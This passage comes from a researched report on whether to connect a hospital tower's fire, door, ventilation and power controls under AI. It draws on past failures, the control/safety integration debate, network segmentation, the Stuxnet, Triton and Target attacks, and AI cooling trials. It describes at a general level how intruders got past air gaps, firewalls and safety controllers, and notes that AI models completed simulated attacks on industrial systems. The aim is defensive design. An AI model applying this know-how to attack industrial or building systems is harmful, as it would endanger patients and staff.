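On 22 March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry nuclear power station were sealing a hole in the wall between a cable room and the reactor building, after running new cables through it. One of them held a candle to the temporary seal to check for air leaks, and the seal caught fire. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's bulletin *Cable Fire at Browns Ferry Nuclear Power Station* (1975), sent out twelve days later, the workers tried to put the fire out on their side. They apparently didn't realise that the draught was drawing it through the wall and that it was spreading along the cables on the other side.

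A later analysis, NRC's *Cable Tray Fire Causes Extensive Damage at Browns Ferry*, gives the sequence for the Unit 1 reactor. The fire began at about 12:20. About 20 minutes later, the operators saw controls and instruments behaving strangely, especially those for emergency cooling. They shut the reactor down at 12:51, but its fuel kept producing heat and still needed water. Three minutes later they lost electrical boards that powered cooling equipment. By about 1 pm the main steam valves had closed by themselves. This cut off the usual route for removing heat and stopped the steam-driven pump that was the last source of high-pressure water.

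The operators then opened relief valves to lower the pressure, so that ordinary low-pressure pumps could supply water. That worked until 6 pm, when the relief valves lost their compressed air and closed. For almost four hours, only the small pumps that serve the control rods kept running. The operators regained control of the valves at 9:50 pm and established normal shutdown cooling the next morning.

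Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, writes that the fire disabled all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems and most of Unit 2's. Lochbaum, who started work at the plant in 1980, heard from a control-room supervisor that light bulbs shot out of their sockets on the control panels. High-voltage wires had touched low-voltage ones as insulation burned away. The fire therefore both cut cables and made electrical connections that no designer had intended.

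It is less clear how close the reactor came to disaster. Lochbaum describes Unit 1 as close to meltdown and credits workers who improvised, for example by running new power cables across open ground. The NRC analysis agrees that the core would have been severely damaged without cooling, but notes that the water stayed at least 1.22 metres above the fuel. It also lists several options that the operators never had to use, such as connecting pumps from Unit 2. Both accounts agree that the water came from equipment outside the emergency systems. The plant survived partly because the fire happened not to damage pumps that nobody had counted as safeguards.

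Engineers already understood the general problem. NRC's *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975* lists an industry standard on the independence of safety circuits from 1974, a year before the fire. But the regulator had issued the plant's construction permit in 1966, and Collins, Levine and colleagues (1976) cautioned in *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* that much of what seemed obvious after the fire had not been evident before it. The NRC adopted stricter rules in 1980. American plants had to keep redundant safety cables at least 20 feet (6 metres) apart or protect them with fire barriers, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The magazine puts the direct loss from the fire at about $10 million and the indirect loss at $300 million to $500 million.

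### The Facebook outage

On 4 October 2021, Facebook and its other services, including Instagram and WhatsApp, disappeared from the internet for about six hours. By the company's own account (Facebook, 2021), the outage began during routine maintenance on the backbone, the private network that connects its data centres. An engineer ran a command to check how much capacity was available, and it disconnected the whole backbone. A checking tool should have blocked the command, but it had a bug.

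A precaution then caused a second failure. Facebook's smaller sites ran the servers that turn web names into numerical addresses, and the company had programmed these servers to stop advertising their location if they couldn't reach the data centres. When a single site loses its connection, this rule sends users to a healthy site. But with the backbone down, every site applied the rule at once, and the rest of the internet could no longer find any of the servers, although they were still running.

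The engineers could not reach the data centres to repair the network, either over the network itself or over the out-of-band network, a second route for managing the equipment. Many of their diagnostic tools had also stopped working because they depended on the missing addresses. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down. It defends that security as worth an occasional slow recovery, but doesn't explain why both networks failed.

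Many people remember this outage for the claim that employees were locked out, which comes from a New York Times report reprinted by San Jose Inside. According to the report, some employees could not enter buildings and conference rooms because their digital badges had stopped working, and security engineers said they couldn't get to server areas. The reporters also had an internal memo that listed security systems among the tools that were down. Facebook doesn't mention badges and says only that the data centres are hard to get into and that arranging access took extra time.

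Other outlets mostly repeated the Times, so they add little evidence. Business Insider could not confirm how widespread the badge failures were, and SFist (2021) noted message-board posts from people who said they worked at Facebook and that their badges were fine. Badges probably did fail at some offices. It is uncertain whether this delayed the repair, because the repair took place at a data centre and no report shows that a failed badge reader stopped the team there.

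Even without the badges, the outage shows that a shared network can make an accident last longer. The boiler calculation leaves this out because layer of protection analysis estimates how often an accident happens. A ten-minute network fault matters far less to a hospital if its engineers can still log in, telephone each other and open the plant-room door.

### Can one controller do both jobs safely?

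Process engineers have argued for decades about whether normal control and safety functions can share hardware. The people arguing usually work for companies that sell one arrangement or the other.

In *Providing independent layers of protection with integrated safety systems*, an undated paper from the automation supplier ABB, Duran and Johnson make the case for sharing. They argue that the independence that matters is functional, meaning that a failure in the control functions must not cause a dangerous failure in the safety functions. They point out that IEC 61511 calls for only as much separation as is needed to avoid compromising the safety system's integrity. A supplier can achieve functional independence inside one product, they say, by having two teams build the same function with different kinds of chip, programming languages and test tools. Memory protection can keep the control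 program out of the safety program's memory.

They also argue that having two separate systems creates risks of its own, because staff have to learn and maintain both, which gives them more chances to make mistakes. Separate safety systems often have one fixed shutdown limit that doesn't suit a plant that is starting up, so operators bypass the limit and may forget to restore it. An integrated system can bypass and restore it automatically.

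McCrea-Steele, who worked for Invensys, a rival supplier, argues for physical separation and diversity in *Integrating control and safety* (2009). He cites another clause of IEC 61511, which requires assessments of protection layers to consider both. He adds that nobody can reliably estimate how often software will fail, so a low calculated failure rate doesn't show that separation is unnecessary. Some codes are stricter than IEC 61511. He quotes the 2001 edition of the US boiler code, which did not allow a burner's safety logic to be combined with any other logic.

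Both sides read the same standard selectively. The clause McCrea-Steele relies on calls for assessors to consider physical separation, which is weaker than requiring designers to provide it. The clause Duran and Johnson rely on permits shared hardware, but whoever shares it has to show that the safety functions remain intact, which can be difficult. ARC Advisory Group, an industry analyst firm that favours separation, says plant operators struggle to identify the shared components of an integrated system without outside help.

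The best evidence for sharing comes from Dow Chemical, where Johnson worked. Dow has run control and safety on combined controllers since the mid-1990s, at hundreds of installations with more than a million input and output points. One plant in Michigan uses them for normal control and about 75 safety functions. That is far more experience than a supplier's demonstration would offer. But the paper says only that the systems worked successfully, without giving the number of control faults, emergency shutdowns or safety failures.

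Those numbers would let engineers test how often a control fault also disables a safeguard. Showing with 95% confidence that this happens in fewer than 1% of control faults would take about 300 faults with no such case, and showing that it happens in fewer than 0.1% would take about 3,000. Dow has so many installations that it may well have seen enough faults to do this, and publishing the record would help more than further argument about clauses.

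Dow also shares sensors between control and safety, which may be less risky than it sounds. In one oven, the same two temperature sensors guide the burner and trigger the shutdown, whereas the conventional design gives one sensor to each function. In either design, if both sensors are the same model in the same oven, heat or a technician's mistake can cause both to fail. Dow's design lets the controller compare two readings at all times, and Dow uses a model that accounts for the sharing to calculate how often to test the sensors. The remaining weakness is the software that interprets the two readings, because an error in it could affect both the burner control and the shutdown.

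The automatic bypass is harder to defend. It removes the danger that an operator forgets to restore the safety function, but it makes that function depend on information from the control system. A control fault that falsely indicates a start-up could then relax the shutdown limit just when the plant needs it, so one fault could affect both control and protection. The designer can guard against this, for instance with a time limit that the control program can't change.

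McCrea-Steele's evidence is also incomplete. In an Invensys survey of more than 200 plant operators, 78% said they kept control and safety strictly separate. The survey measured what customers did or wanted, not whether their plants had fewer accidents. Physical separation and diversity also can't guarantee complete independence, although he claims that only they can. Marszal notes that two pressure or flow sensors with separate connections can still clog at the same time, because the same material flows past both. And if one engineer writes the wrong shutdown limit into the specification, two different machines will both apply it. Duran and Johnson cite a British government study in which inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44% of the control and safety failures examined.

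The same study attributes another 20% to changes made after the system went into service. Separation probably does help here, because most changes are to the control system, and when the systems are separate, those changes never alter the safety programs.

His more persuasive point is that merging the two systems can stop an analyst from counting the control system as protection. Suppose a pump fails once in ten years, the control system catches 9 failures in 10, and the safety system catches 99 of every 100 that remain. The calculated accident frequency is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year. If the systems are merged and the analyst can no longer treat them as independent, the failures caught by the control system no longer count and the calculated frequency rises to 0.001. To restore the original figure, the safety system could fail only 1 time in 1,000. That would require more equipment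 and testing, which could use up the savings from merging.

Neither side has published a comparison of accident rates at plants with shared and separate controllers, so the evidence doesn't settle the dispute, but engineers can reasonably decide individual cases by how reliable the safeguard needs to be. If it has to work only 9 times in 10, sharing hardware reduces protection only slightly, even when a few per cent of faults affect both systems. If it has to work 999 times in 1,000, they have to show that fewer than about one control fault in a thousand can disable it, and few plants will have the records to do that. Physical separation rules out many of the possible causes in a way that an inspector can see, though it doesn't prove that the safeguard meets that target either. For safeguards that have to be that reliable, the engineers who want separate hardware have the better case.

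## How well do air gaps and network segmentation hold?

Separate controllers protect a building against faults, but an intruder can attack all of them if a network connects them. Owners try to prevent this with an air gap or segmentation, which divides a network into zones and controls what passes between them. These barriers stop a lot of unwanted traffic, but they fail when people carry infected files across a gap, when an intruder steals a valid password, or when someone adds a connection and nobody checks it.

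Stouffer and colleagues recommend keeping equipment networks apart from the office network. Office staff need email and internet access, which a network of fan and valve controllers normally shouldn't allow, and companies may check changes to office software less strictly. But many companies connect the two networks to save money or to use data from the equipment. A hospital that charges each department for its energy, for example, has to send meter readings from the plant room to the finance office.

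### The Purdue levels

Engineers often plan the barriers with the Purdue model, which sorts a site's computers by their distance from the physical equipment. Theodore Williams and colleagues at Purdue University developed it around 1990 to describe how information moves through an automated factory, and security engineers adopted it later.

| Level | Contents | Examples in the hospital tower |
|---|---|---|
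| 0 | Sensors and actuators | temperature sensors, damper motors, door locks |
| 1 | Controllers | the small computer above the theatre ceiling |
| 2 | Supervision of one area or system | the screen on which an operator changes set points |
| 3 | Management of the whole site's equipment | the database of past readings |
| 4 | The site's business systems | email, billing, staff records |
| 5 | Company-wide systems | the hospital group's head-office network |

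In the strict version, each level exchanges data only with adjacent levels. If someone in the billing office, at level 4, opens an infected email, the virus has to get past several barriers before it reaches a damper controller at level 1.

The levels do much less to separate one control domain from another. The tower's fire, door, ventilation and power systems all have equipment at levels 0, 1 and 2, so a network could follow the model exactly and still let a hacked door controller send commands to the fans. Newer devices can also bypass the levels. For example, a wireless temperature sensor that reports straight to its manufacturer's cloud service connects level 0 to the internet. Stouffer and colleagues list alternatives, including a model for internet-connected industrial devices, and suggest owners can combine them.

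NIST released a draft revision of the guide by Stouffer and colleagues in September 2026 and took comments until 30 November, but the 2023 edition remains the final version. The draft covers building automation in more detail and adds advice on network design based on zero trust, an approach that checks each request for access instead of trusting everything inside the network. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) had proposed guidance on AI, but the announcement of the draft doesn't list AI among the changes.

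### Zones and conduits

IEC 62443, an international series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, offers a way to separate domains at the same level. A zone is a group of equipment with the same security requirements. A conduit is the set of communication channels between zones, with its own protections. The tower could have one zone for each domain, and the conduit from the fire zone to the ventilation zone could carry only the order to stop the fans.

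The standard's 2020 part on risk assessment requires designers to separate control equipment from business systems, and safety equipment from other control equipment, either physically or logically. If they can't separate the safety equipment, they must treat the whole zone as a safety zone, including the ordinary equipment in it.

Designers also give each zone a target security level from 1 to 4. Level 1 protects against accidents and casual misuse, and level 4 against skilled attackers with large resources and strong motivation. A hospital can therefore spend more on security for its fire alarm than for its lobby lighting.

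A conduit still passes any message its designer has allowed. An intruder who takes over the fire panel can stop the tower's fans, because the panel has permission to do that, but can't change the temperature in an operating theatre, because the conduit doesn't carry temperature commands.

A firewall usually enforces these limits by checking each message's source, destination and type. These checks matter a lot in OT because the equipment often checks nothing. According to *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a guide by CISA, the FBI and three US government departments, most OT networks work without authentication or encryption. On such a network, a controller may obey any message in the right format. If the firewall allows that format without inspecting the commands, it can pass both a request to read a temperature and a command to change it.

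Finer controls, known as microsegmentation, can prevent this. CISA describes permissions for individual data points inside a controller, so a program could read a theatre's temperature but not change its set point. However, each extra rule gives technicians another chance to make a mistake. CISA warns that overly permissive access rules and misconfigured virtual networks, which are meant to keep traffic separate on shared equipment, can undermine the isolation an owner thinks is in place.

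### Buffer networks and data diodes

A buffer network, which security engineers call a demilitarised zone or DMZ, sits between the office and the equipment, usually between Purdue levels 3 and 4. Both sides can contact the servers in it, but no traffic may pass directly between the two sides. In the tower, the database of past readings would send a copy to a server in the buffer, and the finance office would read that copy.

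Remote technicians connect through a jump host, a specially protected computer in the buffer network that serves as the only way in. CISA wants jump hosts to require a password and a second proof of identity, and suggests recording each session. Many operators open a supplier's connection only for an agreed maintenance period.

The buffer stops a virus on an office computer from contacting a controller directly. It doesn't stop a thief who has a technician's password and second proof of identity, or a faulty update that the hospital approves. The jump host is also a shared part, as in the boiler calculation. If it can reach all four domains, an intruder who controls it may be able to reach them too.

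A data diode is a hardware gateway that lets data travel in only one direction. In a common design, an optical fibre has only a light source at the sending end and only a light sensor at the receiving end. An attacker can't use a stolen password or a software bug to send anything back, because the hardware has no return path.

The diode also blocks useful messages. Technicians can't repair the equipment remotely or send it security updates through the diode, and the receiving computer can't confirm to the sender that data arrived. Suppliers add software at both ends to cope with the missing confirmations. Updates have to get in another way, often on a USB stick, which is also how files get across an air gap. CISA considers portable storage a significant route for attackers and advises owners to verify the files' digital signatures and audit the devices that carry them.

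### Stuxnet, Triton and Target

Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, is the best-known attack across an air gap. It sabotaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, but Stuxnet could spread on USB sticks and through local networks, so somebody probably carried it in, knowingly or not. The security company Symantec traced the infections it had recorded to five organisations with a presence in Iran, which makes contractors who visited the plant a likely route.

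The program changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Ralph Langner, a German control-security consultant who analysed the code, found that an earlier version had attacked the separate controllers that protected the centrifuges from excess pressure. An air gap around a whole plant doesn't separate the systems inside it, and the attackers had written code for both sets of controllers.

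The air gap made the Stuxnet attack much harder. The attackers needed detailed knowledge of the plant, a way to get the program inside, and code that could act without outside instructions. Press reports attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, and few other attackers at the time could have paid for all that. Stuxnet is therefore not evidence that air gaps are useless against ordinary criminals.

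In 2017 intruders put malicious software called Triton on the controllers of the safety instrumented system at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down in June and again in August, but only the second shutdown led investigators to the intrusion. The security company FireEye concluded that the intruders had probably caused the shutdown by accident while working on a way to do physical damage.

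MIT Technology Review reported in 2019 that the intruders had been in the company's office network since 2014 and had most likely entered the plant's network through a badly configured firewall. They then reached the workstation engineers used to program the safety controllers. The plant had separate safety controllers, as advocates of physical separation recommend, but the intruders could still reach them through the network.

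The controllers also had a physical key switch that could have blocked the intruders' changes, but someone had left it in the programming position. Stouffer and colleagues advise owners to keep such keys in the "Run" position unless an engineer is programming the controller. This costs almost nothing, and a remote intruder can't turn the key. The controllers' fail-safe design did help, because it stopped production rather than leaving the plant unprotected.

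The Target breach is less relevant to building controls than people often assume. In late 2013, thieves stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from Target, an American retail chain. They got in with credentials stolen from Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration, heating and ventilation contractor. Many accounts therefore describe the breach as an attack through the ventilation system.

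Fazio said in February 2014 that its data connection to Target was "exclusively for electronic billing, contract submission and project management", and that it did not remotely monitor or control Target's heating, cooling or refrigeration. Fazio had an interest in limiting its blame, but no public evidence contradicts its account. The thieves started with access to business systems, and there is no sign that they tampered with the heating or cooling controls.

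At Target, the separation between a contractor's business account and the systems that handled payment cards failed. US Senate committee staff concluded in 2014 that the company appeared not to have properly isolated its most sensitive systems. How the thieves got from the contractor's account to the payment systems is still not fully public. A contractor's billing password can be similarly dangerous to a hospital, even if the contractor has no access to any equipment.

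We can't estimate how often barriers fail from these three cases, because they are famous for the intruders' success and nobody counts the attacks that an air gap or a firewall has stopped. Many attackers also face no serious barrier. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, describes recent attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the affected devices should not have been on the internet, had default passwords or none, and shared a network with other systems. That description of the devices comes from the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, a group of security suppliers that wants the US government to set binding rules, but owners can check for these basic mistakes themselves.

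### What do real networks look like?

The largest recent measurement comes from Forescout, which sells tools for finding and controlling devices on networks. In September 2026 it published an analysis of 47,700 network segments. Only 13% of the segments with at least one OT device contained no other kind of device. For medical devices the figure was 6%.

The headline of Kovacs (2026), *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated*, states this result more strongly than Forescout's method supports. Forescout sorted devices into four categories (office computers, OT, other connected devices such as cameras, and medical devices) and counted which categories shared a segment. As 三村 (2026) points out in *OTネットワークのIT・IoT混在で横展開リスク*, this doesn't test whether the firewalls, access rules or logins work, so it doesn't show that an intruder could move freely through the other 87%.

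The 13% describes how well owners keep equipment apart from other kinds of device. It isn't evidence of how well they separate control domains, which would require a count by function. A segment containing the tower's fire, door, ventilation and power controllers could count as purely OT even though it joins all four domains. Ventilation controllers and the ordinary PC that supervises them need to communicate, but a segment containing both could count as mixed.

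Forescout did sort the devices into 327 functions, and its result for security cameras is more relevant to a building owner. 三村 reports that only 51 of the 2,266 segments with cameras, or about 2%, contained cameras alone. Muncaster (2026), in *Network Segmentation Failures Expand the Corporate Attack Surface*, adds that cameras typically share a segment with workstations and servers. In early 2025, a criminal group called Akira used a camera to get around a company's security software. Forescout also counted more than 300 cases in 2026 in which politically motivated hackers took control of exposed cameras.

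The sample covered 209 organisations and more than 2.5 million devices, but Forescout's public summary doesn't give the organisations' regions, the number in each industry or the dates of collection. For a separate study of more than 700 organisations, Forescout used its Device Cloud, which collects data about devices on organisations' networks. If the segment study used the same source, the organisations were probably customers, who may differ from other owners in ways that are hard to predict.

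The study would also have missed many of the best-isolated networks, because a network with a real air gap can't report to a supplier's cloud. CISA similarly warns that automated inventory tools may give only partial results on air-gapped or highly segmented networks. So the study is good evidence that mixed segments are common among connected networks, but weak evidence that air gaps are rare.

Claroty, a competitor of Forescout, looked for consumer gadgets among over 45 million devices at more than 30,000 sites. In *New Research Uncovers Tens of Thousands of Consumer Devices*, it describes these gadgets as a pathway for attackers. It found 14,624 game consoles in hospitals, mostly children's hospitals, and 13,939 of them (95%) were on production networks, alongside the equipment that staff use to care for patients. Claroty rated 691 of the hospital consoles as high risk.

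Most streaming sticks, by contrast, were on guest networks. Pogorelec (2026), in *Game consoles and Teslas are slipping past OT network segmentation*, notes that the hospitals had probably bought the consoles themselves. Staff may trust a device with an official purpose and put it on the main network, while a visitor's gadget goes on the guest network. An approved AI product could end up on a hospital's main network for the same reason. The consoles are a tiny fraction of the devices in the study, though, and Claroty counted where they were but didn't measure how many attacks began with one.

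Owners generally know that they should segment their networks. In a survey by the network supplier Cisco (2026), which wasn't specific to OT, 79% of security professionals called segmentation a top priority, but only 33% had fully implemented both broad and fine-grained divisions. All three companies profit from concern about segmentation, but they used different methods and their results agree, so the problem is unlikely to be just marketing.

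Segmentation also weakens over time, for example when someone plugs a camera into the nearest free port, or opens a firewall for a contractor and forgets to close it. CISA therefore tells owners to keep enforcing and checking segmentation after they design the network.

### Should identity checks replace separation?

One possible conclusion is that most air gaps don't really exist, so owners should stop relying on them and check identities instead. Under this approach, called zero trust, plugging a laptop into the network in the plant room wouldn't give it access to the tower's fans. The technician would have to prove who they were, and would get access only to the fans they had come to repair. This protects against an intruder who is already inside the network, which a barrier at its edge can't do.

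CISA advises owners not to buy equipment that relies on an air gap or segmentation alone for its security, because attackers can exploit a false sense of isolation. But it also calls segmentation one of the most effective security controls in operational technology (OT), and says that applying office-style zero trust to all OT is neither reasonable nor feasible.

Older equipment is the main obstacle to replacing segmentation with identity checks. Many controllers stay in service for decades and can't check who sent a command, so a gateway or jump host has to check for them. That works only if nobody can send traffic around it, so identity checks on older equipment still depend on segmentation.

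Login systems can also become a hazard in an emergency, for example by rejecting an engineer who needs to start a smoke fan. CISA wants owners to set up short-lived, strictly audited emergency accounts for such cases. These accounts are necessary, but they are also a valuable target for attackers.

An identity system can also become a new shared part. If the hospital uses one directory of accounts for email, door badges and ventilation, an intruder who takes over the directory could gain access to all three. A crash could also lock staff out of them, much as the Facebook outage disabled the tools engineers needed to fix it. CISA tells owners not to connect the office's identity system directly to the equipment's. One of its examples is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that steals account data from office networks. The stolen data can give access to OT if the two sides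 share credentials.

The opposite conclusion is that separation becomes more valuable when attacks require less expertise. In October 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen reported that AI models had met every objective in eight attack scenarios on industrial systems in its isolated laboratory (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*). If AI does some of the work that used to require specialists, more people can attempt such attacks.

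If AI makes attacks more frequent and more effective, a barrier can prevent more intrusions than before while also letting more through. Suppose intruders try to reach the hospital's equipment from its office network once a year, and the barrier stops 9 attempts in 10. It prevents 0.9 intrusions a year and lets 0.1 through. Now suppose AI raises the number of attempts to ten a year and improves them enough that the barrier stops only half. It then prevents 5 intrusions a year and lets 5 through.

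The barrier has become more than five times as valuable, while the hospital suffers fifty times as many intrusions. These figures are invented, and the comparison assumes that every intrusion is equally harmful. With ten attempts a year, the barrier would prevent fewer intrusions than before only if it stopped less than 9% of attempts. Separation can therefore be worth more than before and still allow an unacceptable number of intrusions, so the hospital also needs a second safeguard, such as identity checks. That safeguard helps most if it is independent of the first. If one administrator's password can both change the firewall and open the controllers, an intruder who steals it could defeat both safeguards.

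AI will probably weaken some barriers more than others. A firewall depends on correct software and correct rules, and an AI system can search both for errors quickly and cheaply. It has nothing to search in a missing cable, a data diode or a key in the "Run" position. An attacker can still trick an employee into carrying a file or turning a key, perhaps with AI's help, but needing a person at the site makes the attack slower, riskier and harder to repeat at thousands of sites.

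The case for replacing separation with identity checks is therefore weak, at least for equipment that can hurt people. The hospital would do better to use physical barriers in the tower where equipment rarely needs outside commands, as with the fire alarm and the programming of safety controllers. Identity checks make more sense where people send commands every day, for instance to adjust the ventilation, but the hospital should still keep the domains there in separate zones with separate accounts. Giving a single account write access to every zone would remove most of that protection.

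## What is gained by running several domains together?

An AI system connected to several domains can save energy, find faults sooner, use electricity when it is cheap and give staff a single view of an emergency. The energy savings are sometimes large, but nearly all the measured savings come from better control of heating, cooling and ventilation. The system can achieve most of the other gains by reading data from the remaining domains without controlling them.

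NIST's *AI for Building Systems Innovation (AIBSI) Program* aims to make it practical to integrate ventilation, lighting, security, lifts, energy management and emergency response. NIST argues that engineers often don't understand well how these systems affect one another, and that buildings almost never run as efficiently as their designers intended. The programme page gives no measured results, so evidence for the benefits of integration has to come from trials elsewhere.

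### Google's data centres

The best-known result came ten years ago, when researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained neural networks on readings from thousands of sensors in Google's data centres. Some networks predicted how much energy a centre would use beyond what its computers needed. Others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the system could avoid recommending actions that would break operating limits.

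Evans and Gao (2016) reported in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* that Google tested an AI's recommendations on a live data centre, switching them on and off, and measured 40% less energy use for cooling when they were on. The AI only advised, and people made the changes. Evans and Gao published a graph of one "typical day" and didn't say how long the whole test lasted.

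Two years later the AI controlled the cooling directly in several data centres, choosing new settings every five minutes. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the energy needed per unit of cooling was 12% lower at launch than before AI control, and about 30% lower nine months later. Google again did the measuring. The baselines differ and the engineers deliberately kept the second system within a narrower range, so the 30% doesn't mean that the system had got worse since 2016.

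Google moved from recommendations to direct control because its operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. Direct control therefore mainly saved labour, since the recommendations alone had already saved a lot of energy. It covered only cooling, and neither account mentions doors, fire alarms or power switching. A local control system also checked each command against its own limits.

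### Results from ordinary buildings

Offices and shops are harder to control than data centres because demand changes as people come and go. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane reported energy savings of about 9% and 13% from live experiments at two commercial sites. They used reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions earn the highest score. In this case, using less energy earned a higher score. The AI chose set points for the existing controllers to follow. When it had no safe action, it handed control back to the normal program, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

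Those savings are close to what careful trials usually find. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues reviewed 104 papers in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (2025) and judged that 71% of the demonstrations used methods that may give unreliable results. In the rest, cost savings averaged 13% in commercial buildings and 16% in homes, with longer tests given more weight.

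The review identifies three practices that seem to inflate savings:

- **Simulated baselines.** Some researchers compare the real building under AI control with a computer model of the same building under normal control. The model's errors can be as large as the saving.
- **Short tests.** In winter, an AI can save energy by letting the walls cool down, and the normal controller then has to reheat them after the test. Home trials shorter than a week reported average cost savings of 57%, against 22% for longer ones.
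- **Partial control.** Trials in part of a commercial building reported average energy savings of 27%, against 13% for whole buildings.

*Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) explains why savings measured in one part of a building can be misleading. In its simulated example, an AI heats one quarter of a building during five cold days and lets it get cooler than usual. The heating bill for that quarter falls by $1.83. But heat leaks in from the other three quarters, where the ordinary controller replaces it at a cost of $1.21, so the building as a whole saves only $0.62.

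This is a good argument for putting all of a building's heating under one controller, or at least for making the controllers account for each other's costs, but it is not a reason to add the locks.

The most detailed recent trial took place in an office building at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. *Implementation Lessons and Future Pathways for Scalable Model Predictive Control* (Zanetti, Blum and colleagues, 2026) reports that a predictive controller ran the ventilation of two floors, about 6,000 square metres, for a total of 104 days between 2020 and 2025. The controller acted directly and was not a language model. The laboratory both built the controller and measured the results.

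In the first round, the team alternated weeks of predictive control with weeks of normal control. Over 31 days the controller used about 40% less energy than the building's normal rules did over 27 days. Those rules had run the fans at nearly constant speed all year, so they were easy to improve on. The building's staff then improved them, partly because of what they had learned from the trial. In a second round, 46 days spread over all four seasons, the controller still saved 45%.

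The team also estimated that it would cut annual costs by 61%, assuming experimental electricity prices that changed hourly. The earlier journal paper, *Commercial building HVAC demand flexibility with model predictive control* (2025), gives a more cautious figure of "up to 61%" under the prices tested.

A result from one building, even a well-studied one, can't replace an average across many. Heating, cooling and ventilation use about 35% to 40% of the energy in American commercial buildings, according to NIST's *AI-Optimized Building Controls*. Saving 13% of that energy would cut a typical building's total energy use by about 5%.

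Suppliers tend to quote savings in dollars instead. In Construction Executive's *Your building is talking to you. Artificial intelligence can help you listen*, a vice president of Johnson Controls says that the bank Standard Chartered saved over $600,000 a year at 25 locations, or about $24,000 each, but gives no baseline. By this account, the bank used AI to monitor equipment, so the saving may not have required write access.

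It is also unclear how often the savings exceed the cost of installing and maintaining the AI. Only 13 of the 104 papers in the review by Khabbazi and colleagues reported these costs or discussed related difficulties. Some large suppliers have left this business. Siemens ended its work on predictive control for commercial buildings around 2016, and Johnson Controls dissolved its team around 2019, according to *Why has advanced commercial HVAC control not yet achieved its promise?* (2024).

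### How much of this have language models done?

Running several domains together has brought very little benefit so far. Of the 66 studies that Neubauer and colleagues reviewed, 30 used only simulated or synthetic data, and most of the others used historical records or laboratory tests. The four pilot papers describe three systems in real buildings, because two of the papers cover the same office.

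The evidence for control is weaker still. Of 15 studies, 12 used only simulations and one used historical data. The other two are the papers about that office, where a language model chose set points based on heat maps, sensor readings and occupants' comments, with people still in the loop. Its developers reported energy savings of 47.9% over two periods totalling about seven and a half weeks.

That is an impressive figure from a single office over a short time. A study of a hospital's chillers found a much smaller gain, with the system using 1.9% less energy than an expert's strategy. The developers called it a field study, but Neubauer and colleagues found that the developers had evaluated the system in a simulation calibrated to the plant.

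Language models have also been weak at some of the arithmetic. *Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents* (He and Jazizadeh, 2025) tested an agent with 120 requests based on data from four homes. The agent was accurate in 86% of device-control tasks but only 49% of cost estimates. Newer models would probably do better, but an optimizer calculates costs directly, and nearly all of the reliable field savings come from optimizers and reinforcement learning. Those savings are evidence for AI control of ventilation, but hardly any evidence for letting a general-purpose agent control the whole building.

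### Moving the hospital's cooling to cheaper hours

Electricity prices are a better reason to join domains, because the ventilation system uses the electricity and the power system has the data on prices and demand.

Suppose the hospital tower pays $0.30 per kilowatt-hour in the afternoon and $0.10 at night. On a hot afternoon, its chillers use 1,000 kWh. A controller could instead run them the night before and store the cold water in an insulated tank until the afternoon. The water warms up a little in the tank, so the chillers need 10% more electricity, or 1,100 kWh.

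The afternoon cooling would have cost 1,000 × $0.30 = $300. The night cooling costs 1,100 × $0.10 = $110. The hospital saves $190 a day, although it uses more electricity.

The saving depends heavily on the tariff. A Chicago tariff that Khabbazi and Kircher used charges $0.16 per kWh at peak times and $0.12 at night, so the same shift would save $28 ($160 − $132). Under an Indiana tariff with prices of $0.211 and $0.086, it would save about $116.

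The Indiana prices come from *Adjacent Heat Transfer Effects Can Bias Savings Estimates* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026), which simulated a house with a heat pump through a winter. A predictive controller on the ground floor saved the whole house $62. The paper's formula implies that about $41 of this came from storing heat in the building when electricity was cheap, and $21 from keeping the ground floor cooler.

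Real buildings can shift their demand too. The Berkeley controller, which used the building itself to store cooling, reduced electricity demand during a six-hour peak period by 49% to 69% in the spring and summer of its second round of tests. In the third round, when spring weather was more changeable and several compressors had failed, the reduction ranged from 30% to 80%.

But a timer could run the tower's chillers at night too. If the tariff changes at the same hours every day, the timer might capture most of the $190. AI adds more when prices or the weather vary, because it can adjust how much cooling to store. Li, Fu and colleagues (2022) found that predictive control of a cooling system with thermal storage reduced operating costs by 15.8% and peak demand by 9.6%, compared with a fixed rule that gave priority to the storage.

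The controller in the example needs access to ventilation and power, but not to doors or fire alarms. Even for power, it only has to read the tariff and the electricity meter, not open a breaker or start a generator.

Letting the controller change settings in the power system becomes useful if the hospital also has a battery. The controller can then decide whether to store cheap electricity in the battery or use it to chill water, and avoid creating a new peak in demand by doing both at once. *Model predictive control for demand flexibility* (2022) describes a controller that managed space conditioning, refrigeration and batteries in a small commercial building with solar panels. A hospital could allow this without giving the controller access to its emergency generators.

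### Finding faults and seeing an emergency

Data from several domains can also help staff find a fault before anyone complains. Suppose the tower's ventilation controller orders a damper to open, but the theatre stays warm. If the power meter shows the damper's motor is drawing no current, the motor or its supply has probably failed. If the motor is working and the door system shows that someone has propped the theatre door open, the technician doesn't need to work on the damper.

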